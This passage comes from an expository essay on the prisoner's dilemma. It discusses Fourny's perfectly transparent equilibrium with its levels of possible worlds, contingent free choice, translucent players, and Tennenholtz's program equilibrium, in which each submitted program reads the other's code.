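| Players see only some of the earlier moves | no | yes | yes, if it exists |

These results are for finite games without ties or randomising. In a simultaneous game, as long as at least two outcomes remain, some player still has two options. Because there are no ties, the worst payoffs of those options differ, so the player's threshold is above the lower one, and the next round removes the outcome that gives it. The procedure therefore ends with one outcome or none. No other outcome can be better for everyone than the survivor, because it would have passed every threshold that the survivor passed and so survived too.

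Uniqueness matters because the players can predict one another only by working through the same argument, and this works only if the argument leads to a single answer. Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee that every player does better than they would under Nash's theory or backward induction, as Mary's dinner shows.

### Where does a deviation lead?

The argument against mutual defection assumes that if Rose had cooperated, both players would still have been rational. In the argument for cooperating, Rose cooperates because if she had defected, Colin would have defected too, and she would have got 1. But the second round showed that mutual defection is incompatible with both players being rational in every possible world. So the world that is supposed to make defecting unattractive is impossible.

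*Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (Fourny, 2018) deals with this by arranging worlds in levels. A world's level measures how far its players have worked through the elimination of outcomes. A world at level k is possible if its outcome survives k rounds. If a player in that world changes her choice, she moves down one level, to a world with the worst outcome for her among the surviving outcomes that contain her new choice. If no such outcome survives, she moves to an impossible world.

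Suppose Rose and Colin both cooperate, and ask where defecting would take her:

| Level of the world Rose is in | Where defecting leads | Is that world possible? | How the payoffs compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | both defect, at level 1 | yes | 1 instead of 3 |
| 3 or higher | Rose defects and Colin cooperates | no | no comparison |

At level 2, Rose cooperates for the reason given above. At level 3 and higher, she defects in no possible outcome. The equilibrium is the outcome that is possible at every level. Rose would get 5 in the impossible world where she defects, but cooperating is still rational, because Fourny calls a player rational if no *possible* change of choice would get her more. So at level 3 and higher, cooperating is rational only by default. Sobel made the same complaint about Fischer's infallible predictor.

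Nash's approach puts Rose's deviation in a possible world where Colin's prediction is wrong. Fourny instead stipulates that the players know one another's choices in every world, including the impossible ones. Williamson and Sandgren also used impossible worlds, but they counted what an agent would win there, whereas Fourny has the agent ignore those winnings.

Fourny calls the assumption that players know all the relevant facts in every world "outrageously unrealistic". He conjectures that no useful model can combine this assumption with perfect logical reasoning and rationality in every world. He gives up perfect logical reasoning in his own model, where players reason less far in the worlds their deviations lead to.

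### Is Rose free to defect?

Sobel doubts whether someone with only one possible act can deliberate, and the same doubt applies to Rose. If she can't defect, or can defect only in a world where Colin acts differently, she doesn't seem to be choosing in the ordinary sense.

Fourny (2019), in *Contingent free choice*, replies that freedom can mean two things. An independent free choice has no connection with anything it could not have caused, so those things would have been the same whatever the agent chose, as under Gallow's Causal Independence. A contingent free choice requires only that for each option, there is a world in which the agent takes it. The past and the other players' predictions may be different in that world. On this view, Rose is free even though Colin would have foreseen whatever she did, and her choice doesn't cause his prediction.

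This is a reasonable answer to the objection that predictable people aren't free, and it resembles Craig's answer about divine foreknowledge. But it doesn't establish that Colin would have predicted correctly if Rose had defected. Contingent freedom allows his prediction to vary with her choice, and Fourny acknowledges that the claim that it does vary is an additional assumption.

Contingent freedom is also hard to reconcile with the model of levels. The only possible world in which Rose defects is at level 1, where the players have completed one round of reasoning, and defecting from level 3 or higher doesn't move her to that world. Fourny says elsewhere that a player who picked an excluded option would still have free will, but would show that she was irrational or that the assumptions were false. We then need to know what would happen if the assumptions were false. If Colin would still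 have cooperated, Rose would have gained by defecting, as Nash's theory implies.

Dupuy and Fourny often support their view with entangled particles. When two physicists measure such a pair in the same way, their results match, even if neither measurement can influence the other. Had one result been different, the other would have been different too. This suggests that facts can depend on each other counterfactually without causation. But a physicist chooses what to measure, not the result, so the example doesn't show that anything depends on a *choice* in this way.

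Fourny has since applied the weaker notion of freedom to physics. If measurement results are fixed in advance and nothing travels faster than light, distant results can match only so closely, and experiments exceed that limit. The argument for the limit assumes that physicists choose their measurements independently of how the particles were prepared. *Nashian game theory is incompatible with quantum physics* (Baczyk and Fourny, 2021) treats the experiment as a game between the physicists and nature and drops that assumption, which removes the conflict. *Spacetime games subsume causal contextuality scenarios* (2024) also recommends giving up independent choice to keep the rule that nothing travels faster than light. However, physicists can also avoid the conflict by denying that the results were fixed in advance. The experiments therefore don't show that our choices lack independence, and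 they give Rose no reason to think that Colin's choice depends on hers.

### Players who might be wrong

Real people's predictions are not necessary truths. Dupuy argues, and Fourny accepts, that they don't have to be, because players who *believe* the assumptions will reach the equilibrium. This explains why two believers might cooperate. But if Rose believes the assumptions and Colin doesn't, she cooperates, he defects, and she gets 0. Being certain that they will both cooperate isn't enough either, since she could still think that defecting would have got her 5.

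On the other hand, cooperation doesn't require perfect prediction. Suppose that, whichever option Rose considers, she gives probability r to Colin's making the same choice. Her expected payoffs are

cooperate: 3r + 0(1 − r) = 3r

defect: 1r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r

Cooperating is better if r is above 5/7, or about 71%. EDT recommends cooperating if her credence in a match, conditional on each act, is above this threshold. CDT recommends it only if Colin's choice would have varied with hers to this extent.

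Halpern and Rafael Pass study players between these extremes, whom they call translucent because information about their choices may leak out. Translucent players rule out an option only if its best possible payoff is lower than another option's worst possible payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, this rules out neither option, because cooperating could bring 3, which is more than the 1 that defecting might bring, and defecting could bring 5. The players may therefore cooperate or defect, depending on what they think the other would have done.

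Moshe Tennenholtz found a way to make one player's choice depend on the other's by ordinary causes. Rose and Colin each submit a computer program that can read the other program's code before it chooses. If both submit a program that cooperates when the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, both programs cooperate. If Rose had submitted a different program, Colin's would have defected, and she would have got at most 1. This is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, and it doesn't require anybody's prediction to be necessarily correct. There is also an equilibrium in which both submit programs that always defect, since both get 1 and neither can gain by submitting something else.
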